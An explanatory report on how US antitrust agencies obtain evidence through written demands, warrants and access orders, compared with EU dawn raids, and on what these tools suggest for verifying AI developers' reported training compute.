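# How US antitrust agencies gather evidence without administrative dawn raids, and what compute verification could borrow

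## US antitrust agencies, dawn raids and compute verification: the basics

Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, forbids companies from fixing prices with rivals, monopolizing a market by unfair means, or buying a competitor where the purchase would substantially lessen competition. The evidence of a violation is usually held by the companies involved. European competition authorities can arrive at an office unannounced, on their own authority, and copy what they find. The two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law in the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice, cannot do this in a civil case. They send written demands and hold up mergers until the parties have answered their questions. If the Division suspects a criminal cartel (competitors secretly agreeing on prices or sharing out customers), it can also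 ask a judge for a search warrant. A US regulator that wanted to check how much computing an AI developer had used for a model would face the same choice between requesting records and inspecting the developer's premises.

### The two agencies

The FTC has only civil powers, so it cannot prosecute anyone. According to the FTC (2025), it may investigate almost any business in or affecting commerce, with exceptions that include banks, federal credit unions and common carriers. When the commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, they can issue a complaint and have one of the agency's own administrative law judges hear the case. The losing side can appeal to the full Commission, and the company can then appeal to a federal court of appeals. The FTC can also ask a federal district court for an injunction, which is how it usually stops a merger. In addition to competition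 law, it enforces consumer protection law, which covers "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", including false statements unrelated to competition.

The Antitrust Division brings both civil cases and criminal prosecutions. Its main statute is the Sherman Act, which covers conspiracies in restraint of trade (Section 1) and monopolization (Section 2). According to *Antitrust Statutes* (2022), a chapter of the US Department of Justice's manual for its lawyers, a criminal violation carries up to ten years in prison. The maximum fine is $100 million for a company and $1 million for an individual, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. The department generally keeps criminal charges for agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids or allocate markets, which courts treat as unlawful "per se", meaning without any inquiry into their effects. It has also brought criminal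 monopolization charges. The Clayton Act, which covers mergers, is enforced only through civil cases.

The two agencies' powers overlap a good deal. The FTC's power over "unfair methods of competition" covers any conduct that would violate the Sherman Act, so in principle it could pursue a price-fixing cartel in a civil case. In practice it routinely refers possible crimes of that kind to the Division, according to the 2008 edition of the US Department of Justice's Antitrust Division Manual. The agencies also clear each new investigation with each other before opening it, so that a company does not receive two sets of demands about the same conduct. Routine clearance takes a few days. Some of the internal procedures in the 2008 edition may have changed, since it is old and the US Department of Justice's *Division Manual* (2025) consists of a notice that a revision is under way.

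### A European dawn raid

A dawn raid is an unannounced inspection of business premises by an authority looking for evidence. It is administrative when the authority orders it itself, in a civil or regulatory inquiry, without having to suspect a crime. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has this power under Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003, the procedural law for EU cases on cartels and abuse of a dominant position. The Commission's *Inspections* calls these inspections "dawn raids". Under the European Union (2009) text of the regulation, the Commission orders an inspection by a decision that states its subject, purpose and starting date, after consulting the competition authority of the country concerned. Inspectors may then enter any premises, land or vehicle of the business, examine its records in any medium, take copies, seal rooms and files, and ask any member of staff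 to explain what they find. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 1% of its total turnover in the preceding year, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it continues to refuse. Breaking a seal can also lead to a fine. EUbusiness' *Commission fine on E.ON for breach of seal during inspection* (2008) reports that the Commission fined the German energy company E.ON Energie €38 million because inspectors who had sealed collected documents in May 2006 returned the next day to find the seal broken.

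Judges have a limited role in this system. If a company resists, the member state must help the inspectors, with police where necessary, and some national laws then require a judge's permission. The judge may check that the Commission's decision is authentic and that the use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Commission's file. The rules are stricter for private homes, where the Commission needs a reasonable suspicion that relevant records are there and a national judge must authorize the visit beforehand.

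The police probably do more than the fines to deter companies from refusing an inspection. A company that held out for a whole year would face at most the 1% fine and daily payments adding up to about 5% of a year's turnover, while the fine for the cartel itself could reach 10%. A company that obstructs an inspection is still liable for the larger fine, but might avoid it if the evidence never came to light. Allegations of obstruction still arise. Euronews' *Temu accused of obstructing EU inspection in Ireland* (2026) covers one against the online retailer Temu, in an inquiry under the EU's separate rules on foreign subsidies.

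### What US law has instead

Because the Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, neither US agency can enter a company's premises on its own decision in a civil case. When the Antitrust Division suspects a crime, it can send agents in with a warrant if it persuades a judge that there is probable cause (a factual showing that a search will turn up evidence of the crime). Gidley and Sokol (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Antitrust Enforcement*, describe the difference from Europe as one of timing, since an American judge reviews the grounds for a search before it happens, while European courts review a Commission raid afterwards. Their European example is the 2012 *Nexans* judgment, in which the EU's General Court held that the Commission had not shown reasonable grounds for an inspection covering all electric cables.

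Gidley and Sokol prefer the American order, in which a court reviews a search before it happens, because a court that later finds a raid too broad cannot undo the disruption or make investigators forget what they read. Their preference is not surprising, since Gidley is a partner and Sokol a senior adviser at White & Case, whose clients are companies. But they also concede the other side's main point, that surprise lowers the risk that documents are destroyed, and they accept that the warrant standard is sometimes easy to meet.

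The two systems differ less in cartel cases than in other cases. EU competition fines are expressly not criminal, so the Commission uses the same inspection power whether it suspects a cartel or an abuse of dominance. American investigators can also search a suspected cartel member's offices without warning if a judge approves first. They cannot do this in a merger review or an ordinary civil monopolization case. Even the criminal searches are rare, according to Mayer Brown's *Competition Dawn Raids*, a law firm's briefing from May 2026, although the firm thinks that the Division's new cash rewards for whistleblowers may lead to more of them. The Division announced the first reward, of $1 million, in January 2026.

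Inspecting a company's premises is also less useful than it used to be. Mayer Brown describes the European Commission struggling with cloud storage, disappearing messages and staff who work from home on their own phones. The Commission does not find its existing power of entry sufficient, and as of May 2026 it was preparing to propose powers to order companies to preserve data, access anything reachable from the inspected premises, and compel interviews.

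### How a case becomes civil or criminal

Whether the Antitrust Division can use a warrant depends on whether it treats a matter as civil or criminal, which it decides early and usually by the type of conduct. Under the US Department of Justice's 2008 manual, the Division handles mergers as civil matters and per se price fixing as criminal. Staff begin with public sources, other federal agencies and whoever complained. Except in unusual circumstances, they may not contact companies in the industry at this stage, partly because a phone call could tip off the subject of the inquiry. They then write a memo proposing a preliminary investigation. The memo normally includes a first view on whether the matter is civil or criminal, and the preliminary investigation takes from a few weeks to a few months.

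The choice between a civil and a criminal investigation becomes formal when the Division first issues compulsory process, a demand for evidence that a court can enforce. The investigation is civil if the Division issues a civil investigative demand (CID), which requires documents, answers or testimony before a complaint is filed, or a second request, which demands more information and extends the waiting period in a merger review. It is criminal if the demand is a subpoena from a grand jury, a panel of citizens that investigates possible federal crimes and decides whether to indict. The Assistant Attorney General who heads the Division must approve both CID and grand jury investigations. For a grand jury, the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Enforcement* (2022) adds a test of whether the Division would be likely to prosecute if the evidence confirmed the suspicion.

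Prosecutors do not always bring criminal charges over conduct that looks like a per se crime. The 2008 manual lists four situations in which criminal prosecution may be inappropriate: the case law is unsettled, the issues are truly novel, earlier decisions by prosecutors may have caused confusion, or there is clear evidence that the people involved did not understand the consequences of their actions. Unless one of these is clearly present, staff should start with a criminal investigation.

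That default also preserves surprise, because a CID tells a company that the Division is looking at it and would forewarn it of a search months later. Moving from a criminal investigation to a civil one is also restricted, because grand jury material is secret. In *United States v. Sells Engineering* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Justice Department lawyers who took no part in the grand jury proceedings need a court order, on a showing of particularized need, before they can use the material in a civil case. A 1987 decision let the lawyers who ran the criminal case continue to use it themselves. The Division therefore cannot simply use the grand jury to collect evidence for its civil teams.

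### The routes side by side

The legal threshold for a civil investigative demand (CID) is low. Practical Law's *DOJ and FTC Antitrust Investigations* (2023) explains that both agencies issue CIDs without going to court and need only reason to believe that the recipient holds information relevant to the investigation. The FTC issues them under the FTC Act, and the Division under the Antitrust Civil Process Act, which the US Department of Justice (2018) cites as the governing law for its civil investigations. The FTC can also issue special report orders, which require a company to answer questions in writing whether or not anyone suspects a violation. The last row gives the Commission's inspection power for comparison.

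| Route | Legal basis | Who authorizes it | What it obtains | Notice to the recipient | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC subpoena | FTC Act, Section 9 | One commissioner, under a Commission resolution | Testimony and existing documents | Written demand with a deadline | Court order, then contempt of court |
| FTC civil investigative demand | FTC Act, Section 20 | One commissioner, under a Commission resolution | The same, plus written answers, reports and tangible things | Written demand with a deadline | Court order, then contempt of court |
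| FTC special report order | FTC Act, Section 6(b) | The Commission | Written answers and reports | Written order with a deadline | Daily penalty, after a default notice and 30 days' grace |
| Antitrust Division civil investigative demand | Antitrust Civil Process Act | Assistant Attorney General | Documents, written answers and testimony | Written demand with a deadline | Court order, then contempt of court |
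| Second request | Clayton Act, Section 7A | The agency reviewing the merger | Documents and information about the deal | Written request, after the parties' own filing | The deal may not close; injunction and civil penalties if it does |
| Grand jury subpoena | Federal criminal procedure | Prosecutors, once the Assistant Attorney General has approved a grand jury investigation | Documents and testimony | Written demand with a deadline | Contempt of court |
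| Search warrant | Federal criminal procedure | A judge, on probable cause | Whatever the warrant lists; agents search for it themselves | None before agents arrive | Agents may enter by force |
| European Commission inspection | Regulation 1/2003, Article 20 | The Commission | Entry, copies of records, seals and answers from staff | None needed before inspectors arrive | Up to 1% of yearly turnover, plus up to 5% of average daily turnover per day |

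The search warrant is the only US route that comes without warning, and the only one that a judge must approve before investigators use it. Under the others, the company learns what the agency wants before handing anything over, and its own staff and lawyers search the files and decide which are responsive to the request. They may usually do this honestly, since concealment can itself bring criminal charges, but the agency cannot directly see what they left out.

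### Training compute and the problem of self-reporting

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Lawmakers use the total as a rough proxy for a model's likely capability, and attach duties to models above a set number of FLOP. Compute verification means checking a developer's statement of its training compute against independent evidence. A regulator might doubt the stated figure because a developer close to a threshold gains by counting low, and the count leaves room for judgment, for example on whether to include abandoned runs or later rounds of training. Nobody can determine the exact total from the finished model, and the logs that would confirm it belong to the developer or to the company that rents it the chips.

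Companies do give authorities wrong figures in merger reviews, and it can take years to establish this. In October 2026 the European Commission fined the building materials company Kingspan €40 million for incorrect or misleading information in a merger review that dated from 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *EU slaps €40m penalty for false claims in construction sector merger* (2026). The Commission found four infringements, all of them at least negligent. One concerned how Kingspan tracked the use of a type of wall panel. An outsider can hardly check an internal metric like that, or a compute figure, without the company's own records.

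Surprise inspections keep people from destroying or altering records before investigators see them, and prevent the company under investigation from choosing what to hand over. The question is whether written demands can do the same. For suspected cartels, the Antitrust Division can also ask a judge for a search warrant. Reporting a wrong compute figure is not in itself an antitrust crime, so a verifier who borrowed from the antitrust agencies would have to start with written demands.

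## What the Fourth Amendment allows: demanding records and entering premises

The Fourth Amendment prohibits "unreasonable searches and seizures". The Supreme Court applies it less strictly when regulators demand records than when they want to enter a building. A demand for records is easy to justify, and the company can challenge it in court before paying any penalty. Regulators usually need a warrant to enter the private parts of business premises against the owner's wishes. But they can get one on easier terms than the police can, and a judge can issue it without telling the company. This weakens the common claim that the Constitution rules out administrative dawn raids.

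### Demands for records

The leading case on records is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946). The official who enforced federal wage and hour law demanded payroll records from two newspaper companies, and papers showing how much of their business crossed state lines. Both companies refused, arguing that the law did not cover them. One of them, a New Jersey publisher, sold fewer than 300 of its 23,000 daily copies outside the state. They also argued that a court should decide whether the law covered them before anyone saw their books, and that the official was fishing for evidence without having charged them with anything.

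The Court ruled for the official. Nobody had tried to enter the companies' premises or seize their papers, so no actual search had taken place. A demand for records was at most a "constructive" search, meaning a search by analogy, and the Amendment required much less of it. The agency does not need a pending charge. Before enforcing the demand, a judge has to find that Congress authorized the investigation and had the power to do so, and that the documents are relevant. The agency also cannot demand more documents than the inquiry needs. A corporation and its officers cannot withhold corporate records by claiming the privilege against self-incrimination.

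The argument about coverage also failed. The agency could use its subpoena to find out whether the law applied, because otherwise any company could stop an inquiry at the outset by denying that it was covered. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer that refused to show its records because, by its own count, it had stayed below a compute threshold, provided that Congress had authorized the inquiry.

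The Supreme Court went further in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), a case about the FTC's own powers. Twenty salt producers and their trade association were under a court decree that restricted how they priced and sold salt. They had reported on their compliance, and the FTC had accepted the reports. A little over four years later, the FTC ordered new, far more detailed reports, including prices and terms of sale since January 1944, and gave the companies 30 days to file them. Morton Salt and International Salt refused.

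The FTC had no evidence that either company had broken the decree. Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the Court, thought it was enough that the agency had at most a suspicion, or what he called a curiosity. He compared the agency with a grand jury, which can investigate on suspicion or simply to make sure that nobody is breaking the law. Courts still apply the test he set out, under which a demand stands if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant.

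A demand can still exceed the agency's power if it is too sweeping and too unrelated to the matter under inquiry. One of the salt companies warned that the FTC might next require car manufacturers to file automobiles with their reports, and Jackson agreed that the agency's power stopped well short of that. But a company that thinks a demand is excessive must first ask the agency to narrow it, which neither salt company had done. The penalty for not filing was then $100 a day, and the companies feared that the government could let it build up while avoiding a court test of the order. The Court left open what judges could do about this, though Jackson was not prepared to say they would be powerless.

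### Entry and the administrative warrant

The rules for entry began with local building inspectors. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Camara v. Municipal Court of the City and County of San Francisco* (1967) concerned a tenant who refused three times to let housing inspectors in. He was apparently living in premises where the building's permit did not allow it. The Court decided a business case, *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), on the same day. The owner of a locked warehouse had turned away a fire department inspector during a routine citywide check. A court convicted him and imposed a suspended $100 fine.

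The Supreme Court ruled for both men, holding that a city could not prosecute someone for insisting on a warrant, even though the inspectors were enforcing safety codes and not looking for criminals. In *See*, the Court reasoned from its earlier cases on subpoenas. An official cannot issue and enforce a subpoena on the spot, and the recipient can have a judge review it before being penalized for refusing to comply. The Court found it untenable to deny these protections when an inspector wanted to physically search a warehouse.

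The Court also made these warrants easy to get. A judge may approve an inspection that meets reasonable legislative or administrative standards for inspecting the area, according to the central passage of *Camara* as quoted by Casebriefs, a study site for law students. The city does not have to suspect anything about the particular building. The Court reasoned that many dangers, such as faulty wiring, are invisible from the street. It also considered the intrusion limited because inspections were neither personal "nor aimed at the discovery of evidence of crime", a condition that an antitrust inspector would have trouble meeting.

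Three justices dissented. Justice Tom Clark called the new procedure a "newfangled" warrant system that would reduce judges to rubber stamps, and predicted that many more people would refuse entry once they could. San Francisco's inspectors had met fewer than ten refusals in a year under a law that required people to let them in. In Portland, Oregon, where home inspections were voluntary, residents refused 2,540 of 16,171 visits in 1966, or about one in six. Clark may have been right about households, but the evidence on businesses pointed the other way. Eleven years later, the government could not show the Court any widespread pattern of businesses refusing entry.

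That later case, *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), is the closest to a modern regulatory inspection. A 1970 workplace safety law let federal inspectors enter any workplace and did not mention warrants. In September 1975 an inspector arrived at Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. The agency's selection process had picked the business, and nobody had complained about it. The owner asked for a warrant. The inspector had none, so the owner kept him out of the area where the employees worked. He refused again in January 1976, when the inspector came back with a court order. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the owner five to three, holding the law unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed inspections without a warrant or an equivalent.

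The Court then explained what the agency would have to show to get a warrant. It could present specific evidence of a violation, without having to meet the criminal standard of probable cause. Or it could show that it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as how an area's workers were spread across industries and how often each kind of workplace should be visited. The purpose was to keep field inspectors from choosing the targets themselves. The owner would also learn from the warrant what the inspector could look at and where the inspection had to stop.

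The government's main argument for inspecting without warrants was that some hazards are easy to hide, and an owner who turns an inspector away has time to hide them while the inspector gets a warrant. European authorities make the same argument for dawn raids. The Court answered that most owners would consent, and that after a refusal the inspector could obtain a warrant *ex parte*, from a judge who hears only the government's side, and return without notice.

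This answer is weaker for records than for machinery, because someone can delete files in the hours between the refusal and the second visit. An agency could avoid this delay by getting a warrant before the first visit. In *See* the Court left open when officials may do that, but remarked that surprise may often be crucial in inspecting businesses. In *Barlow's* the government objected to routine advance warrants only because of the work they would create for inspectors and courts, and the Court doubted that this burden would be unmanageable.

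Employees in any trade can report what they see at work, and the government can use those reports without a warrant. In *See*, the Court also said it was not questioning licensing programs that require an inspection before a business opens or a product goes on sale.

### Trades that officials can inspect without a warrant

Courts allow some inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries. The Supreme Court applied this exception to liquor in *Colonnade Catering v. United States* (1970) and to firearms dealing in *United States v. Biswell* (1972). In *Barlow's*, it explained that anyone who enters such a trade knows about its long history of government supervision and in effect accepts that supervision. The Court rejected the government's argument that every business in interstate commerce was in the same position, because that would turn the exception into the rule.

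Authority to inspect without a warrant does not necessarily include authority to force entry. In *Colonnade*, federal agents had forced the lock on a caterer's liquor storeroom. The Court accepted that Congress could authorize warrantless inspections of liquor dealers, but held that the agents had no right to use force because Congress had chosen to punish refusal with a fine.

In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed warrantless inspections of mines. Federal law required inspectors to visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, so owners knew what to expect. The Court also decided that an industry didn't need a long history of regulation to qualify, because that requirement would exclude new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power. This leaves some room to argue that other young industries, including data centers, could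 qualify too.

*New York v. Burger* (1987) supplied the test that courts now use. Police officers had entered a junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for the owner's license and for the list of vehicles that state law required him to keep. He had neither. The officers checked serial numbers in the yard and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search, holding that a warrantless inspection of a closely regulated business is reasonable on three conditions:

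- The government has a substantial interest behind the regulation. In *Burger* this was car theft.
- The regulation would not work without warrantless inspections.
- The statute does the job of a warrant. It tells owners that inspections will take place and what they may cover, and it limits the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

New York's law met the last condition because it limited inspections to business hours and to the vehicles and records covered by the licensing rules. The Court did not object to the officers finding evidence of a crime during the inspection.

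*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) narrowed the exception. A city ordinance required hotels to keep a guest register and show it to any police officer who asked. A hotelkeeper who refused on the spot risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court struck down the inspection provision by five votes to four. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the majority, counted only four industries that the Court had ever accepted as closely regulated: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. The Court declined to add hotels because the licensing and hygiene rules that applied to them applied in some form to many other businesses. Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, thought hotels were regulated at least as extensively as junkyards.

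Under *Patel*, a business outside the exception must be able to put its objections to a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty for refusing to comply. The requirement is modest in practice. An officer could hand the hotelkeeper a simple subpoena, and a hearing would be necessary only if the hotelkeeper moved to quash it. An officer who reasonably suspected tampering could guard the register until the hearing. The Court also confirmed that police could still obtain the register with an administrative warrant, including one issued *ex parte*, without notice to the hotelkeeper. This comes close to allowing a regulator to arrive unannounced if a judge has approved the visit. An officer can easily guard a paper register, but keeping records on remote servers unchanged would require an order to whoever runs the servers.

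Federal appeals courts have since applied the exception to some industries but not others. In *Zadeh v. Robinson* (2019), state medical board investigators had visited a doctor's office with a subpoena demanding patient records immediately. The Fifth Circuit held that medicine was not a closely regulated industry and that the doctor should have had a chance to seek review before complying, but it gave the investigators immunity from damages because the law had been unclear. The Eighth Circuit treated commercial trucking as closely regulated in *Calzone v. Olson* the same year, and the Ninth Circuit did the same for California's massage businesses in *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* in 2021. Lower courts have thus extended the exception beyond the four industries in *Patel*, but a company in an industry without detailed rules of its own still has a good case for insisting on a warrant.

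### The FTC's right of access

Section 9 of the FTC Act has contained what looks like an inspection power since 1914. It gives the Commission's agents access "at all reasonable times" to the documentary evidence of any company under investigation, with a right to copy it. The same sentence gives the Commission its subpoena power. The section does not mention warrants or force. If a company refuses, the Commission can ask the Attorney General to seek a writ of mandamus, a federal court order to comply.

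The Commission soon tried to use the clause broadly. In 1921 the Senate asked it to investigate the tobacco trade, and it had also received complaints that manufacturers were controlling resale prices. It demanded to see every letter and telegram that American Tobacco had exchanged with its wholesale customers that year. It demanded the same from another manufacturer, P. Lorillard, along with correspondence with salesmen and trade associations. Both companies refused, and the dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *FTC v. American Tobacco Co.* (1924).

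The Commission lost. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the statute gave access to documentary evidence, not to all documents. The Commission could not read everything to see whether it contained evidence. It had to give some ground for thinking that particular papers did, and its demand had to be reasonable. A year later, the Court decided a similar case, *Federal Trade Commission v. Baltimore Grain Company* (1925), in a single sentence that cited the tobacco ruling.

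Holmes was interpreting a statute, but he clearly had the Fourth Amendment in mind. He wrote, in a passage the Court quoted again in *Oklahoma Press*, that only "the most explicit language" would persuade him that Congress meant to allow fishing expeditions into private papers. He declined to discuss whether Congress could allow them "if it tried".

Much of the tobacco ruling no longer limits written demands. The wage and hour official in *Oklahoma Press* used a subpoena power that Congress had borrowed from the same Section 9, and the Court found the language explicit enough. It explained the tobacco case as a reaction to the Commission's claim of unlimited access. In *Morton Salt*, Jackson dismissed the old objection to fishing expeditions as a "colorful and nostalgic slogan", but he still cited the tobacco case for the point that a demand can be too sweeping. Neither decision made the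 access clause a right to enter a company's premises and read its files at will.

The clause survived in a more limited form, the access order. The Federal Trade Commission's *Operating Manual*, an old set of instructions for staff, describes it as a compulsory order that only the Commission can issue, either alone or with a subpoena. The manual's model order names the company's places of business and requires it to open certain files during ordinary business hours, in this example agreements not to compete that the company signed in three particular months. The Commission's agents take the documents out of the files, unless the company prefers its own staff to do it, and the agents may borrow the documents for copying. The company can withhold privileged documents if it lists them, and it can petition to limit or quash the order.

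One advantage of an access order over a subpoena is therefore that government agents can look through the files where the company keeps them. But the order does not take the company by surprise, because the company receives it in advance, knows which files the agents want, and has until the compliance date to go through them first. The manual cites only one court case on access orders, from 1975, so the Commission may seldom have used them.

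*Procedural Fairness in Antitrust Enforcement: The U.S. Perspective* (Yoo and Wendland, 2019) still lists access orders among the FTC's tools, but it also reports that the Commission's website described many parts of the manual as outdated. The FTC's rules are better evidence. The January 2024 edition of *Inquiries; Investigations; Compulsory Processes* defines compulsory process as a subpoena, a civil investigative demand, an access order or an order for a report. It makes the civil investigative demand the only form allowed in investigations of unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC can therefore still use access orders in antitrust cases, but not to investigate a false compute figure as a deceptive statement.

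### What the Constitution forbids and what Congress has not enacted

The Constitution would not let Congress authorize administrative dawn raids like the European Commission's, in which the agency orders its own inspections of ordinary businesses and fines those that refuse. Under *See*, officials must use a warrant procedure to force their way into private business premises or prosecute the owner for refusing entry. Under *Patel*, they cannot punish a company for refusing to hand over records on the spot unless it has first had a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The exception for closely regulated industries is little help, because antitrust law applies to almost every trade, and *Barlow's* rejected the argument that the exception could extend that far.

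The claim is wrong if extended to every unannounced inspection in a civil case. An agency may arrive without notice if a judge has issued a warrant *ex parte*. The agency does not have to suspect a crime, or even a violation if it chose the company under a neutral plan. The Constitution would allow Congress to let antitrust investigators apply for such warrants, but Congress has not done so.

Congress has created powers of entry in other fields. The wage and hour law in *Oklahoma Press* let officials "enter and inspect" workplaces as well as demand records, and the workplace safety law still allowed inspections after *Barlow's*, but with a warrant requirement. Food and drug law is the best comparison because Congress changed it after a defeat in court. In *United States v. Cardiff* (1952), as a footnote in *See* recounts, the Supreme Court held that the food and drug statute did not oblige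 companies to admit inspectors without a warrant, and Congress amended the statute in response. But after the tobacco ruling, Congress left the FTC's access clause almost unchanged. A 1975 amendment extended the clause from corporations to individuals and partnerships but added nothing about entry or warrants.

The FTC would probably lose if it asked for an administrative warrant under Section 9 as it stands. The workplace safety law named factories, machinery and equipment, and allowed entry "without delay", whereas Section 9 mentions only documents. Under *American Tobacco*, judges should not read a broader power into Section 9 unless Congress has spelled one out.

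A new statute would close part of the gap with Europe, perhaps more than critics of dawn raids would like. With an administrative warrant, a judge would review the search beforehand, as Gidley and Sokol prefer. The judge would require less than in a criminal case, but more than a national judge can require of the European Commission when a company resists, because the American agency would have to justify its choice of target.

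There are two serious doubts about how far such a statute could go. *Camara*, *See* and *Barlow's* all involved physical conditions such as wiring, fire hazards and machinery. The Court mentioned in *See* that officials sometimes enter premises to inspect financial books and records, but none of the three cases approved a warrant to search through a company's correspondence. A court would be much more likely to approve a warrant for named logs or ledgers than one to copy every executive's email, which would closely resemble the search that Holmes rejected.

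The other doubt is whether an agency could use an administrative warrant to look for evidence of a crime. The Court accepted a lower standard in *Camara* partly because the inspectors were not looking for such evidence. In *Michigan v. Clifford* (1984), which arose from a search of a burned house, it made clear that officials who are mainly looking for criminal evidence need a criminal warrant. The Court accepted the evidence of crime found in *Burger* because it turned up during a genuine regulatory inspection. Price fixing is a crime, so a company would have a strong case that an "administrative" search for a cartel was a criminal search conducted under a lower standard. Administrative warrants are therefore least suited to cartels, the classic target of European dawn raids. They would suit checks on a merger condition or routine checks of figures that a company already has to report, where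 the agency can choose whom to visit from a schedule and does not need to suspect anyone.

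## Subpoenas, civil investigative demands and special reports

Since antitrust investigators cannot apply for administrative warrants, they get most of their civil evidence outside merger reviews by sending companies written demands. A company faces no immediate penalty for refusing a subpoena or a civil investigative demand (CID). The agency has to ask a court to enforce the demand, and the company risks punishment only if it disobeys the court's order. Special report orders carry a daily penalty that starts without a court order, but the amount is tiny for a large company.

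### Authorization and drafting

Before the FTC issues a demand, its commissioners vote to adopt a resolution that describes the subject of the investigation and authorizes compulsory process. Staff then draft the demand, and one commissioner signs it. A resolution can cover a whole industry. In November 2023 the commissioners voted 3–0 for a ten-year resolution on products and services that use artificial intelligence or are advertised as using it. While it is in force, staff need only one commissioner's signature for each new demand to an AI company. A demand can also rely on more than one resolution. The FTC used two for a CID it sent to the American Academy of Pediatrics in January 2026.

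At the Antitrust Division, which has no commissioners to pass a resolution, the Attorney General or the Assistant Attorney General in charge of the Division issues each CID.

The main part of a demand is the schedule, which lists the documents and answers the agency wants and the period they should cover. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* requires each FTC CID to state the conduct under investigation and the law that conduct may have violated. The FTC must also describe the documents clearly enough for the recipient to identify them, and allow a reasonable time to collect them.

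Staff tend to draft demands broadly because they don't know what records a company keeps. In May 2025 the FTC sent a CID to Media Matters, a nonprofit that monitors conservative media. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, the FTC asked for every study the group had done or commissioned on social media advertising or digital advertising platforms, "all data sets and code" needed to replicate the studies, and the group's regular financial statements and budgets. An AI developer could receive a similar request for its training logs and the code used to calculate compute from them.

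### Service, preservation and negotiation

An FTC investigator can hand the CID to an executive, leave it at the company's main office or send it by registered or certified mail. The company must start preserving relevant records when it receives the CID, or earlier if it reasonably expects an investigation or a lawsuit. Its lawyers usually tell employees to stop deleting relevant material and have the IT department turn off automatic deletion. The agency depends on the company to take these steps, although destroying records to obstruct the inquiry is a crime.

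The company then negotiates the demand with the agency's staff. Under the FTC's rules, it must discuss the demand with them within 14 days of receiving it, or before the deadline for a formal objection if that comes first. The Commission will normally not consider objections that the company did not raise in these talks. Much of the discussion is about whose files the company will search (lawyers call these employees "custodians"), how far back the search will go and which search terms it will use. If the FTC has asked for every relevant email since 2018, for example, the company might offer two years of email from a dozen executives. The staff may accept that as a first step and keep the right to ask for more. Senior staff can narrow a demand or extend its deadline without another vote.

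The company hands over the material in batches, which lawyers call a rolling production. It often starts with records that are easy to find, such as organization charts and contracts. It can withhold documents covered by legal privilege, such as confidential advice from its lawyers, but must give the agency a list of them.

This can take a long time. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, received a CID on the same day as Media Matters. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025), NewsGuard said that by January 2026 it had handed over more than 41,000 pages and taken part in at least ten working sessions with FTC staff, who still wanted more.

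### Certificates and testimony

Since the company searches its own files, the agency relies on an oath that the search was complete. For an FTC CID, someone who knows how the company gathered the documents must swear that the company has produced all the required material in its possession, custody or control. The company must also answer written questions under oath or explain why it objects to them.

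The oath gives the person who signs a strong reason to check, because a knowingly false statement can lead to prosecution. It is less effective at catching honest mistakes, since an employee who has never heard of a second set of training logs can swear in good faith that the company has handed over all its logs.

Investigators can test the written answers by questioning people. Under the U.S. Code, a witness questioned by the FTC testifies under oath in a closed session, with only the witness's lawyer, the FTC's officer and a stenographer present. The lawyer can advise the witness in confidence about any question, but can object only on the basis of a legal right or privilege. If the witness refuses to answer, the Commission can ask a court to order an answer. A witness who claims the privilege against self-incrimination may still have to testify under the federal immunity law, which stops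 prosecutors from using the answers against them.

The witness has 30 days to review the transcript, correct it with reasons and sign it. For good cause, the Commission can let the witness read the transcript but not have a copy, which presumably makes it harder for later witnesses to match their accounts to earlier ones. Even so, the testimony is less spontaneous than the answers European inspectors get from staff during a dawn raid, because an FTC witness knows the date in advance and can prepare with a lawyer.

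### What each demand can obtain

The FTC's CID is the most flexible of the three main demands.

| | FTC subpoena | FTC civil investigative demand | Antitrust Division civil investigative demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of inquiry | Antitrust | Antitrust or consumer protection | Civil antitrust |
| Existing documents | Yes | Yes | Yes, including evidence that parties exchanged in other lawsuits |
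| Testimony | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Written answers to questions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Newly written reports | No | Yes | No |
| Tangible things | No | Yes | No |
| Service on a company abroad | Not by mail | Yes | Yes |
| First formal objection goes to | The Commission | The Commission | A federal district court |

Written answers and reports are most useful when no existing document contains the fact the agency needs. The FTC could use a subpoena to obtain a developer's logs and question its engineers. A CID would also let it require the company to calculate its total training compute, explain what it had counted and swear to the answer. But the FTC could use a CID only to investigate possible antitrust violations or unfair or deceptive practices, so it could not issue one just to check a developer's figures.

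The FTC can demand tangible things as well as written reports like those at issue in *Morton Salt*. A CID could in principle require a company to submit a storage drive or other computer hardware. But the company would know what the FTC wanted before sending it, and would choose when to disconnect it.

The FTC once mailed a subpoena to the Paris offices of Saint-Gobain, a French manufacturer. In 1980 the D.C. Circuit held that the FTC Act did not authorize this, and Congress added service abroad to the CID statute the same year. The FTC can now serve a company abroad under the rules that apply to lawsuits, and the federal district court in Washington, D.C. can enforce the demand if the company has enough connection to the United States for due process. The Antitrust Civil Process Act gives the Division a similar power. Neither provision helps much if the company has no American business or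 assets, since a foreign court might not enforce the order.

### Objections and refusal

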